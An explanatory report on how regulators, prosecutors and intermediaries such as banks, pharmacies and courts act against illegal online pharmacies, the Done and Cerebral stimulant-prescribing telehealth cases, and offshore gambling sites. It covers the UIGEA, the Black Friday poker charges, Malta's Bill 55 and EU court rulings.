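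### Prosecutions and warning letters

Prosecution works best against a pharmacy that operates like an ordinary company. CanadaDrugs, based in Winnipeg, had named owners and a known brand, and had served American customers for years. In 2018 it pleaded guilty in a federal court in Montana over unapproved drugs sold to Americans, in a case that also involved counterfeit cancer medicine. It forfeited $29 million, paid a $5 million fine and agreed to give up its domains and end the illegal sales. Its founder received probation, with the first six months under house arrest.

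CanadaDrugs had a great deal to lose by remaining a fugitive, and Canada cooperates closely with American prosecutors. Neither is true of a Russian affiliate programme. CanadaDrugs' customers may also have moved to another foreign site, perhaps a worse one, because the case did not make drugs cheaper in the United States.

The FDA usually starts with a much milder step, a warning letter that lists a seller's violations and asks for a reply, normally within 15 working days, but imposes no penalty. An anonymous site can ignore the letter or reopen under another name. The letter may do more good by alerting other companies. Once the FDA has publicly named a site, a registrar, bank or carrier can no longer easily say that it didn't know, and the FedEx case failed over that question of knowledge.

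### The trade in 2026

Erectile dysfunction drugs were still the largest category of seizures in the 2026 Pangea operation. High demand for GLP-1 medicines, which treat diabetes and help people lose weight, has also created a market for illicit versions that sell online for as little as $10, according to INTERPOL. Some contained sibutramine, a drug that many countries have banned because of its links to heart attacks and strokes. Thai police found more than 300 vials of two such medicines at a beauty clinic that filled online orders.

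Other sellers label peptides for muscle growth or fat loss as "research chemicals" or "cosmetic peptides", though no regulator has approved a dose for people. They exploit differences between legal categories as well as between jurisdictions. INTERPOL also reports a sharp rise in seizures of ivermectin and of fenbendazole, a dewormer for animals, which sellers promote as cancer treatments.

In the most serious recent American case, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged 18 people in September 2024 with selling counterfeit pills made with fentanyl or methamphetamine through fake online pharmacies. They linked the scheme to at least nine deaths. GlavMed's customers mostly seem to have received something like what they ordered, but people who buy from a fake pharmacy today may be taking a much larger risk, and the site can look just as professional.

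Sellers also rely less on websites. Most of the 4,000 links that police investigated in the 2022 Pangea operation came from social media and messaging apps. A seller on these apps needs no domain and perhaps no checkout page, so the app's operator becomes the main intermediary.

Illegal pharmacies are also finding it easier to do without card payments. Cards brought in over 95% of revenue at one large pharmacy fifteen years ago, and programmes that lost them tried Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin with little success, as McCoy and colleagues reported. Few shoppers owned bitcoin in 2012, but many more people now hold cryptocurrency or can make an instant bank transfer from a phone, and payment systems built for AI agents could add another route. The card networks have therefore probably lost some control over this trade, though it is hard to say how much.

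Regulators still have some leverage over illegal pharmacies that take cryptocurrency. Many buyers will hesitate to send it to a stranger because the payment usually can't be recovered, whereas a customer who pays by card can dispute the charge if nothing arrives. The seller also has to convert the cryptocurrency into money they can spend, often through an exchange or bank that regulators can reach.

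### The case against relying on intermediaries

Strict certification rules exclude some pharmacies that might be safe. NABP's certification excluded Canadian online pharmacies as a class, so none could qualify by proving the quality of its drugs. This matters most to Americans who have a valid prescription but cannot afford to fill it at home.

The Justice Department replies that Canadian regulators do not oversee drugs that Canadian pharmacies ship to the United States, and that many of these pharmacies sell drugs from countries with weak regulation. The CanadaDrugs case partly supports this argument, which justifies inspecting foreign pharmacies closely more than it justifies excluding all of them. The sales records also suggest that blocking would harm most customers less than critics fear, since drugs for chronic and acute illnesses made up only 13% of GlavMed's drug revenue and 6% of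 SpamIt's. Losing access could still be serious for the customers who bought those drugs.

Complaints to card networks have a different bias, because they protect brands ahead of patients. A pharmacy that switched from Viagra to an unapproved generic version could escape a trademark complaint without becoming any safer. Two software sellers kept their bank accounts by dropping only the complaining company's products.

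Private companies also make rules that closely resemble law. Google admits that it "errs on the side of caution" with pharmacy sites, and an advertiser that disagrees can appeal only through Google. LegitScript says that Visa and Mastercard recognise its certificate when they approve online sellers, and that many platforms require one. A pharmacy that fails to get the certificate could lose both its advertising and its card payments, even if no court has found that it broke the law.

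The same pressure could work against providers whom some governments want to protect. Card networks, search engines and carriers do business in both Texas and New York. A shield law that binds New York's clerks does not require a payment company to keep serving a doctor who mails abortion pills.

There are good arguments for letting a company act against a pharmacy before a judge does. Courts are far too slow for sellers who change domains in minutes, and banks and advertising companies have always chosen their customers. Someone also has to decide which pharmacies are legal, and in the FedEx case the government expected an intermediary to know but wouldn't tell it. But these arguments don't justify denying the pharmacy a later appeal to someone outside the company. The account can stay closed during the appeal, so an illegal seller would gain very little from the delay.

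## Stimulant prescriptions by telehealth: Done and Cerebral

Done and Cerebral, two American telehealth companies, grew during the pandemic by treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) online, often with stimulants such as Adderall. Unlike illegal online pharmacies, they used licensed doctors and nurse practitioners, and patients could collect their tablets from an ordinary pharmacy. Yet a jury convicted Done's founder and its senior doctor of distributing drugs illegally, and Cerebral paid to settle a federal investigation into its prescribing.

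Neither company had to move abroad to find easier rules, because the federal government had suspended the strictest one.

### The in-person rule and its suspension

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had got it from an online pharmacy, on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which generally forbids clinicians to prescribe controlled drugs over the internet to patients they have never examined in person, as the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) recounts.

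The Act has seven exceptions for telemedicine. One covers public health emergencies, and another allows the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to create a special registration for remote prescribers, which took the agency 18 years. In the meantime, the DEA used the emergency exception to suspend the in-person rule in March 2020, and it has since extended the suspension four times, according to DEA (2026). DEA (2025) explained that the latest extension was partly meant to avoid a backlog of patients who needed appointments.

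Clinicians still had to see the patient by live video, follow state law, and prescribe for a "legitimate medical purpose" in the usual course of professional practice. An outsider would find it much harder to judge whether a prescription had a proper purpose than to check whether an in-person visit took place, so the suspension removed the easiest rule to enforce and left regulators relying on a vaguer one.

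### How Done worked

Ruthia He, who was not a doctor, founded Done and ran it from California. The state bars ordinary companies from practising medicine or employing doctors, so that unlicensed people cannot influence medical decisions. Done therefore had a second company, Done Health P.C., with the psychiatrist David Brody as its sole incorporator. In the indictment, *United States of America v. Ruthia He and David Brody* (Department of Justice, 2024), prosecutors alleged that Done Health P.C. was a front and that the founder controlled both companies.

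Done charged its members a monthly fee and spent more than $40 million on social media advertising. Some of the advertisements persuaded people who had other conditions or were simply inattentive that they had ADHD, according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026), a government account of the trial evidence. The company capped first visits at half the length of a typical examination. According to the indictment, it also limited the patient information prescribers could see and told them to prescribe stimulants even to people who did not qualify.

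After the first visit, members could get refills without another appointment. Done's software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician signed the prescription. Done paid clinicians only for their "patient load", the number of patients they wrote prescriptions for that month, and nothing for later consultations. Ruthia He wrote that the aim was to "use the comp structure to dis-encourage follow-up".

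Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month and signed a prescription every 30 seconds. At that speed, a clinician could renew 1,000 patients' prescriptions in just over eight hours. Clinicians were not paid for calling patients, and they would have lost income by stopping a patient's prescription.

Brody prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 members without evaluating any of them or reading any of their records. Some members went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric care, and in some cases after they had died. Done fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not follow these practices, and it did not let its independent practitioners discharge patients.

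Some prescribers allegedly treated patients in states where they had no licence, though most of the case did not depend on this. In the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yina Elizabeth Cruz* (2024), prosecutors accused a nurse practitioner authorised in New York and New Jersey of also prescribing to Done members in states where she had no authority. An ordinary licence check could have caught that, but it would not have caught her signing refills for New Jersey patients without contact.

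### Charges and sentences

Prosecutors charged Done's founder, Ruthia He, and Brody in June 2024, in the Justice Department's first drug-distribution case over prescribing through a telehealth company. In November 2025 a jury convicted both of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, of four counts of distribution and of conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice.

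In July 2026 the court sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. The fraud consisted of false statements to insurers, such as claims that patients had already tried other drugs without success. Insurers paid more than $12 million as a result.

The government said at sentencing that the scheme had distributed over 37 million pills, slightly fewer than the 40 million in the indictment. Neither total shows how many went to people without ADHD. A prescription can be illegal even if the patient has ADHD, because the clinician must also follow normal professional practice.

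A grand jury indicted Done itself in December 2025, along with a Florida practice called Mindful Mental Wellness. Bloomberg Government's *Telehealth Firm Indicted on Alleged $100 Million Adderall Scheme* (2025) calls the indictment highly unusual because the Justice Department more often settles with companies. The maximum penalty on the drug charges is twice the proceeds, which would have little effect if the company had already spent or moved the money.

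The prosecution of the founder, Ruthia He, nearly failed for a similar reason. As the investigation advanced, she moved operations and millions of dollars to China, set up a shell company, and looked up countries that do not extradite. Agents stopped her on the way to a flight to Hong Kong in February 2023 and took her passport. Four months later she secretly obtained a Chinese travel document, and after her arrest the court kept her in custody as a flight risk. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if she had caught the Hong Kong flight, prosecutors might have been able to prosecute only the doctors and nurses who signed the prescriptions.

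### Cerebral's settlements

Cerebral, which investors valued at $4.8 billion in 2021, avoided a trial by agreeing in November 2024 to pay about $3.65 million under a non-prosecution agreement with federal prosecutors in Brooklyn. The prosecutors said its business practices had encouraged the unauthorised distribution of controlled drugs, including by pushing clinicians to prescribe more stimulants so that patients would keep subscribing.

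Earlier that year, Cerebral had agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The case was about Cerebral sharing patients' health data for advertising and making subscriptions hard to cancel, not about whether patients needed their drugs.

The investigation seems to have changed Cerebral's behaviour long before it paid anything. Done's indictment describes another telehealth company, whose description fits Cerebral, that stopped prescribing stimulants on the day news broke of a grand jury subpoena. Done's leaders knew about this and carried on. A subpoena may be enough to stop a company with prominent investors and other products to sell, but Done offered few treatments besides stimulants and would have lost most of its business by stopping.

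### Who noticed, and how long it took

The first warnings came from people inside the company or close to its patients. Clinical leaders repeatedly warned of "legal consequences". Three mothers testified that they had tried to stop Done from prescribing to their children. Members called the company a "pill mill", and some shared advice online on how to get stimulants from it easily. Done could ignore these warnings because complaints to the company did not cut off its income or its supply of drugs.

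In March 2022, about two years after Done's incorporation, national news reports described how easy it was to get ADHD drugs online. National pharmacy chains then began to block Done's prescriptions. Pharmacists can see the drug, the dose and the prescriber, and they share legal responsibility for a controlled-drug prescription. DEA can revoke a pharmacy's registration if its pharmacists ignore that responsibility. Parcel carriers have no such duty, which probably helps explain why pharmacies acted against Done while FedEx waited for the government to name illegal sellers.

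The pharmacies' refusals did not stop Done. Ruthia He gave the pharmacies false assurances about the company's safeguards and created Mindful Mental Wellness to get around the refusals, much as illegal pharmacies moved to a new bank after losing an account. The Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* dates some of the refusals to 2023.

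State prescription databases do not appear in the government's account of how the problem was discovered. They record the controlled drugs each patient receives, which makes it easy to spot someone who gets Adderall from four doctors. But a Done member who received one prescription a month from one licensed clinician would look much like a patient in proper care. The clinician's total number of prescriptions might look suspicious, but only if somebody checked it, and Done could spread patients across many clinicians to lower each one's total.

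Prosecutors charged the two executives 27 months after the first national reports, and the executives were sentenced 25 months later. Criminal cases are bound to be slow, but a subscription service can sign up tens of thousands of people in that time. The pharmacies acted much sooner, without having to prove a crime.

### A licensed name on the prescription

Done's clinicians were supposed to protect its patients, but the company controlled how much time they had, what they knew about each patient, whom they could discharge and which work was paid. The automatic refill request made another month of stimulants the usual outcome, and a clinician had to spend unpaid time to decide otherwise. Clinicians were still legally required to sign prescriptions, but a signature no longer showed that anyone had thought about the patient.

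The clinicians had some power because they could refuse to sign prescriptions. Some refused or raised concerns, while others made hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. State boards could discipline those who signed without reviewing the prescriptions, but Done chose its prescribers partly for their willingness to prescribe and could look for more like them.

Ordinary clinics also pay by volume and rush appointments, and that alone does not make their care illegal. Done combined these pressures with deliberate deception, and the trial could not show how much damage each would have done alone. The case supports the fairly modest conclusion that a regulator cannot infer that patients are safe just because a named professional signs each decision. The regulator also has to know whether that professional can see the records, take more time and refuse without losing money. The same applies to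 doctors who review an AI system's decisions.

Regulators may find this kind of arrangement harder to punish when the drugs are less dangerous. Ruthia He had no medical licence to lose, and prosecutors charged her under drug-trafficking law, which applies to anyone. A company that handed out antibiotics in the same way would face no such charge. Authorities would have to rely on fraud law, consumer protection law or the rules against companies practising medicine, and Done had already disguised its ownership to get round the last of these.

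### Patients who relied on the services

Many people with ADHD have good reasons to want treatment online. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, said one of his patients in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours if the in-person rule returned (Backus, 2026, *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth*). He also warned that people who already hesitate to seek mental health care may give up when it becomes harder to get. This is one doctor's experience, but it fits the earlier finding that new patients drove the growth in out-of-state mental health care after states waived their licensing rules.

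Closing a bad service can also hurt patients who used it to treat a real condition. The day after the indictment of Done's executives was filed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned that losing access to stimulants could raise the risk of injury and overdose. It estimated that the disruption could affect 30,000 to 50,000 adults, some of whom might turn to illegal sellers of counterfeit pills.

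The CDC estimated how many people might be affected, but nobody seems to have counted how many lost treatment or came to harm. Eighteen months later, when the Justice Department announced charges against the company, it still gave advice to "patients receiving treatment at this practice", so some may have stayed throughout. Those patients would have avoided a sudden break in treatment, but they would have remained with a provider whose executives a jury had just convicted.

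The danger to patients is a stronger reason to plan their transfer before making arrests than to leave such a company alone. A clinician who never checks for side effects also serves patients with ADHD badly, and Done kept supplying stimulants to people after warnings that they had stimulant-induced psychosis.

### The permanent DEA rule

The DEA's permanent rule, published on 2 December 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Clinicians will need a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined in person. The basic registration covers lower-risk drugs such as Xanax. The advanced registration adds stimulants and is open to seven specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology, according to *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026).

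Clinicians must also get a DEA telemedicine registration for each state where they have patients, unless they are exempt. Each registration costs $55 and lasts three years, so registering in all 50 states would cost $2,750. State licensing law still applies.

The pandemic terms continue during the changeover. DEA expects to open applications by 15 June 2027, and clinicians who apply by 15 August can keep prescribing while they wait for a decision, so patients should not face a sudden gap in January.

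The January 2025 proposal was stricter. For the highest-risk drugs, it would have required doctor and patient to be in the same state and capped remote prescriptions at half of a clinician's total for those drugs. The American Psychiatric Association warned that this cap could cause "significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026). The cap would have made Done's model very difficult to operate, but it would equally have restricted a careful psychiatrist who works only by video.

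DEA also dropped a plan to register online platforms, one of three registrations it had proposed, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*. This looks like a more serious loss, because DEA could probably have suspended or revoked a company's registration for setting bad policies, without waiting years for a criminal verdict. The final rule's registration requirements apply to individual clinicians, whom a company like Done can replace.

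The new record-keeping may make up for some of this. Clinicians must check the prescription databases of their own state, the patient's state and certain others. Pharmacies must report data on prescriptions written under the special registrations from January 2028, while clinicians have until 2032 to start reporting. A prescriber with thousands of stimulant patients should then be easier to find, if DEA has the staff to look. The reports would help less if a company hired more prescribers to keep each one's numbers ordinary.

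## Offshore gambling sites

An offshore gambling site takes bets from people in places where it has no licence. Unlike an online pharmacy, it ships no goods, so customs officers and parcel carriers can do little to stop it. But players still have to send money to the site and collect their winnings. Governments have therefore mainly targeted payments, although they have also prosecuted founders, blocked websites and licensed similar sites at home.

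### Where the sites are based

Antigua began licensing online betting companies in the 1990s. One of them, World Sports Exchange, took sports bets from Americans, although the Wire Act, a 1961 US law, bars betting businesses from taking such bets across state or national borders. The company's co-founder, Jay Cohen, was charged under the act and flew home to fight the case. A New York jury convicted him in 2000, and he received 21 months in prison. His partners stayed in Antigua, and the company kept operating for more than a decade.

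Other companies moved to save tax. The British bookmaker Victor Chandler went to Gibraltar in 1999 so that his customers could avoid betting duty, and William Hill and Ladbrokes moved their online sports betting there ten years later. Since late 2014 Britain has required any gambling company with British customers to hold a licence and pay tax, wherever it is based. The bookmakers could keep their offices in Gibraltar but no longer saved the duty. They complied because they wanted to keep advertising openly in Britain, and a site that did not want to do so would have had less reason to comply.

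Mondaq's *The long and winding road for the Maltese gaming industry* recounts how Malta set out in the early 2000s to become a gambling hub. It joined the EU in 2004, which gave its licensees a legal argument for serving the whole bloc. Curaçao offered a cheaper licence with less scrutiny of applicants. Until a new law in December 2024, a handful of private companies there held master licences and sold sublicences to hundreds of sites.

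### The 2006 Act

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 makes it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, bank transfers or cheques for illegal online bets. Whether a bet is illegal depends on other federal and state laws. The Act does not punish players. Regulations under the Act require banks and card networks to have procedures for blocking the payments, but they did not have to comply until June 2010.

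Publicly traded companies left the American market almost at once. PartyGaming, which ran the largest poker site and was listed on the London Stock Exchange, earned more than three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. Its shares lost over half their value in a day. It closed its American business and later paid $105 million under a non-prosecution agreement. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, stayed and picked up many of PartyGaming's customers. They argued that poker was a game of skill and that the gambling laws did not cover it.

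The Act therefore removed the companies that were easiest to supervise and left the market to those most willing to take legal risks. American players could still gamble online, but they had less reason to trust the companies holding their money.

### The April 2011 charges

On 15 April 2011, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against 11 people, including founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. The charges included bank fraud, money laundering and gambling offences. Prosecutors alleged that, because American banks were refusing gambling payments, the companies' payment processors had set up sham online shops that claimed to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Some processors later went to small banks that needed money and allegedly offered one in Utah a $10 million investment in return for handling poker payments.

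The authorities also seized the sites' domain names and froze dozens of bank accounts. Within days the companies stopped offering real-money games to Americans. PokerStars repaid its American customers within weeks, but Full Tilt could not, because it owed players around the world about $390 million and had about $60 million in the bank.

The payment blocks helped cause this shortfall. When Full Tilt could no longer find a processor to collect deposits, it still credited players' accounts with about $130 million that it never collected. It also paid its owners hundreds of millions of dollars. Its regulator, on the Channel Island of Alderney, suspended its licence only in late June, ten weeks after the American charges. Players who had relied on that licence learned of the shortfall from an American prosecutor rather than from the regulator.

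PokerStars agreed in 2012 to pay $731 million in a settlement that also gave it Full Tilt's assets, and most of Full Tilt's customers eventually got their money back. PokerStars' founder, Isai Scheinberg, stayed out of American custody until 2020. He then pleaded guilty and was fined $30,000, with no further prison time. The charges changed the companies' behaviour quickly, mostly because the government controlled their money and domains.

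### How much play stopped

Nobody could count bets on offshore sites directly, so the available figures are industry estimates of how much players lost.

| Year | American losses at online gambling sites | Worldwide losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about $5.9 billion | about $12 billion |
| 2010 | about $4 billion | nearly $30 billion |
| 2012 | about $2.6 billion | about $33 billion |

The first row comes from the consultancy Christiansen Capital Advisors, and the others from the American Gaming Association, which represents casinos and wanted offshore sites gone. Their methods differ, so the exact declines are unreliable. But Americans' share of the market fell from about half to under a tenth, which is too large a change for the difference in methods alone to explain. The 2006 Act and the 2011 charges probably caused much of it, though growth in Europe and Asia would have reduced the American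 share anyway.

The Act seems to have reduced online poker less than the totals suggest. Over six months in 2009 and 2010, Ingo Fiedler and Ann-Christin Wilcke of the University of Hamburg tracked about 4.6 million online poker accounts and found that the United States was still the largest national market three years after the Act.

After April 2011, some professional players moved to Canada or Mexico to keep playing on PokerStars. Many others stayed in the United States and switched to smaller sites that still accepted Americans. One of these, Lock Poker, closed in 2015 owing its players millions of dollars, and there was no company like PokerStars to repay them.

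### Antigua's case against the United States

Antigua took the United States to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, in dispute DS285. It argued that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign recreational services and that this promise covered gambling. The United States said it had never meant to include gambling.

In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed with Antigua that the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services. It also accepted that the American laws against remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals, which is a defence under WTO rules. But a country can't use that defence to discriminate, and it failed in part because another federal statute appeared to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races. The United States could have complied by treating both alike, but it changed nothing,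 and a second panel ruled against it in 2007.

Antigua then asked for the right to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation. The United States suggested $500,000. The arbitrators awarded $21 million, because most of them assumed that the United States would have complied by opening only horse-race betting to Antigua. A country that wins a WTO case usually retaliates by taxing the loser's exports, but Antigua is so small that this would have hurt its own shoppers more than American companies. The arbitrators therefore let it suspend protection for American copyrights, patents and trademarks up to the value of the award.

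The WTO gave final permission in 2013, and Antigua announced plans for a website that would sell American films and music without paying their owners, but it apparently never opened one. American officials had warned that "government-authorized piracy" would discourage foreign investors, and Antigua depends heavily on American tourists. The United States had meanwhile begun to withdraw its promise on gambling and offered trade concessions to the EU, Japan and several other members as compensation.

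By the Antiguan government's account, employment in the industry fell from more than 4,000 people to fewer than 500 by 2013. Antigua had won the legal argument, but the United States could ignore the binding ruling without much consequence. American law didn't change, so anyone who took American bets still faced the same risk.

### Malta's Bill 55

EU countries normally recognise and enforce each other's court judgments under the Brussels I bis regulation. Austrian players have tried to use this rule against Maltese casinos. Austrian courts treat a gambling contract as void if the company has no Austrian licence, so players can sue to recover their losses. Specialist companies finance many of these lawsuits.

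Malta responded in June 2023 with an amendment to its Gaming Act, introduced as Bill 55 and now Article 56A. *The curious case of Bill 55* (2023), by the Maltese law firm GVZH, reproduces the wording. Article 56A bars legal action against a licence holder, or its current or former officers, if the action undermines the legality of providing gambling from Malta and concerns an activity that Maltese law permits. Maltese courts must also refuse to recognise or enforce foreign judgments in such actions.

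Suppose an Austrian court orders a Maltese casino to repay €50,000 to a player because the casino had no Austrian licence. The player asks a Maltese court to enforce the judgment, since the casino keeps its money in Malta. The games were lawful under Maltese law but the Austrian court treated them as unlawful, so Article 56A requires the Maltese court to reject the request. If the casino had instead refused to pay out a jackpot, a judgment against it would not imply that its games were unlawful, and Article 56A should not apply.

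In *MGA addresses queries on Bill 55 following recent remarks in the media*, the Malta Gaming Authority, the country's regulator, calls the amendment's scope "highly restricted". That describes the wording fairly, but the amendment blocks the refund claims that threaten the industry.

Within weeks, on 21 July 2023, a Maltese judge relied on the amendment to block an Austrian player's claim against TSG Interactive, a company in the PokerStars group, according to Practice Source's *Legal shield for gaming pits Malta against the EU*. Mizzi (2026) reports in *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment* that Maltese courts have consistently held such Austrian judgments contrary to public policy. Repealing the amendment might not change the result. The corporate services firm CSB Group describes a January 2026 judgment that refused an Austrian claim without using Article 56A,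 relying directly on EU law and the public policy exception in Brussels I bis.

Malta's amendment resembles the American shield laws for abortion providers, but it protects an industry that the Maltese government calls "essential" to its economy. It is also harder to defend, because Malta agreed to enforce other member states' judgments when it joined the EU, while New York can argue that Texas is a separate sovereign on abortion.

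### The operators' case and the EU court's answer

EU treaties give a company based in one member state the freedom to provide services in the others, so operators argue that a Maltese licence should be enough. The Malta Gaming Authority says in its *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A* that its rules already protect players' money, minors and vulnerable people in every country its licensees serve. A second national licence would repeat those checks at the company's expense. A national ban may also protect a state monopoly's income more than it protects players.

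The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) partly agrees with that last point. In *Gambelli* (2003), it ruled that a state which encourages people to gamble for the benefit of its treasury cannot cite public order to justify restricting gambling. But the court has repeatedly rejected the much broader principle that the operators need, which is that permission to operate in one member state allows them to operate in all the others.

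In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) again ruled that a member state may ban online games that another member licenses. The case involved a German player who lost money on two Maltese companies' slot machines and lottery bets. A state with such a ban may also treat the contracts as void and let players reclaim their stakes, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-440/23* (2026). Germany's later decision to license such games did not legalise the earlier bets. The court reasoned that EU countries have no common gambling law and differ in their moral and social views, so each may choose its own level of protection.

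EU law allows refunds of gambling losses but does not guarantee them. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against players who sought refunds of money they lost before the Netherlands licensed online gambling (Evans, 2026, *Dutch Supreme Court rules against players in pre-regulation losses cases*).

The CJEU has still not ruled on Bill 55 itself, but the question has reached it through a lawsuit in Vienna. Spielerschutz Sigma, a company that finances players' claims, had paid a lawyer for an opinion on the amendment. The lawyer concluded that it so plainly broke EU law that Maltese courts could not apply it. A Maltese court applied it a few weeks later. Spielerschutz Sigma sued the lawyer for the fee and its losses, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the opinion had been right.

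On 19 November 2026 the CJEU declined to rule on whether Bill 55 was lawful, because the Vienna court did not need the answer. Under Austrian law the lawyer is not liable for a wrong opinion if it was reasonably defensible when given (CJEU's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026)).

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the court, had also recommended dismissing the question but answered it in a non-binding opinion in case the judges disagreed. CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (2026) summarises his view that Article 56A is "manifestly incompatible" with Brussels I bis. In his view, a Maltese court may not refuse an Austrian judgment just because it thinks the Austrian court got EU law wrong, and economic harm to Malta is not a matter of public policy under the regulation. This reasoning looks hard to answer, because an operator that thinks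 Austria's monopoly is hypocritical can argue that in the Austrian courts, which can refer the point to the CJEU.

The European Commission opened a formal case against Malta in June 2025 and gave it two months to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a formal opinion and then take Malta to court, as EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance* (2025) explains. The case was still open 17 months later, and Maltese courts can keep refusing judgments in the meantime, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law*. The Commission has not made gambling a priority. It decided in 2017 to close its gambling unit, as Investigate Europe's *EU citizens lose out as Malta regulatory ‘sledgehammer’ protects gambling giants* notes.

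### Money and directors outside Malta

Players have found ways to enforce their claims without Malta's help. One player won a refund claim in Austria against Mr Green, a Maltese casino. When it did not pay, he asked an Austrian court to freeze its accounts in Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden. Mr Green had ended its contract with an Austrian payment company in 2021 after losing similar cases, and the player feared that it would move its remaining money to Malta.

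An EU court can issue such a freezing order if there is an urgent risk that the debtor will put the money out of reach. In May 2026 the CJEU ruled that judges may count both the debtor's past conduct and a law like Malta's as evidence of that risk (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-198/24* (2026)). Bill 55 may therefore make it easier to freeze a Maltese casino's money elsewhere in the EU.

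The directors are also at risk. An Austrian player sued two directors of Titanium Brace Marketing, a Maltese casino company in liquidation. The directors argued that Maltese law applied and did not make them liable. In January 2026 the court held that a player's loss occurs where the player lives, so Austrian law would normally govern the claim (CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-77/24* (2026)). The Malta Gaming Authority called the ruling "neither groundbreaking nor unexpected", according to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*. The ruling could still matter a good deal to individual directors, because Article 56A protects them in Maltese courts but does not protect assets they hold in other countries, such as a house in Spain or a bank account in Germany.

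### Blocking websites

Australia bans online casinos but licenses online sports betting. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) asks internet providers to block illegal sites, which they usually do through the domain name system (DNS), which matches web addresses to servers. Between the first requests in November 2019 and early 2025, providers blocked more than 1,100 gambling sites and sites that advertised them. ACMA also counted about 220 services that had left the Australian market since it began enforcing tougher rules in 2017.

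Like the pharmacy sites closed in Operation Pangea, many blocked casinos return under a slightly different name, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much gambling stopped. Players can also avoid a block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be elsewhere. The departures are better evidence, because a company that leaves gives up revenue. But ACMA had also written to the companies and could refer their directors for border alerts, so the departures cannot be attributed to blocking alone.

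Blocking probably works best on people who don't know that a site is illegal. A casual player who sees a warning may give up, but someone with a gambling problem has a strong reason to look for the site's new address.

### Opening a licensed market

Many governments have concluded that players will leave offshore sites only if they have a legal alternative. Ontario opened its market to private companies in April 2022, when officials thought about 70% of the province's online gambling was going to unlicensed sites. In later Ipsos surveys, about 85% of online players said they used licensed sites. American states began licensing online casinos and poker in 2013, and PokerStars obtained a New Jersey licence two years later, under new owners.

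Surveys like Ontario's overstate the change because they count players rather than money, and some people use both licensed and offshore sites. The Dutch regulator has measured both players and money. The Netherlands opened its market in October 2021, and by 2025 more than nine in ten players were using licensed sites, but those sites received only about half of the money. The people who lose the most had apparently stayed with offshore sites or returned to them.

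Dutch rules gave some gamblers a reason to switch to illegal sites. Since October 2024, licensed sites have had to check whether adults who want to deposit more than €700 a month can afford it, and the gambling tax rose in 2025 and again in 2026. Operators say such measures drive customers to illegal sites, which is plausible, though they would oppose the tax anyway. A government can win back nearly all the gambling by making its licensed market as permissive as Curaçao's, but it would lose the protections that licensing is meant to provide. The Dutch result suggests that affordability checks protect moderate gamblers fairly well and heavy gamblers much less.

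Austria now plans to follow. Its government agreed in June 2026 on a reform centred on online gambling, according to *Austria confirms plans to open online gambling market* (Dawson, 2026). *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Malta objected to the bill under an EU procedure that lets other member states comment, so Austria cannot adopt it before 7 December. Maltese companies could gain from a market they can enter legally, but how many do will depend on the details of the licence.

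### Casinos that take cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency removes much of the control that the 2006 Act gave to banks. A player buys coins on an exchange and sends them to the casino's digital wallet. The player's bank sees a payment to the exchange, not to a casino, so a system that blocks gambling payments does not catch it. Prosecutors can still charge the operator, but they lose the easy daily enforcement that card networks provided against both casinos and illegal pharmacies.

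The largest of these casinos, Stake, started in 2017 and operates under a Curaçao licence. The Financial Times reported that it made $4.7 billion from players' losses in 2024, more than many groups that run physical casinos. Its founders live in Melbourne, but Australian law bars them from offering the site to people in Australia. Stake geoblocks Australia, Britain and the United States. Australian authorities could prosecute the founders because they live there, which may be one reason the company blocks Australians.

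Advertising for such sites is easy to find. InsideBitcoins, the news site that published Halvorsen's article on Bill 55, also links to lists of the "best Bitcoin casinos" and of casinos that run on the messaging app Telegram and so don't need a website that ACMA could block.

After pressure from the Netherlands, Curaçao passed a new law that abolished sublicences and gave a public regulator direct control. Some operators have since turned to Anjouan, an island in the Comoros that sells gambling licences. When one offshore centre tightens its rules, the least careful companies seem to move to another, which is a good reason to look for businesses that cannot move so easily.

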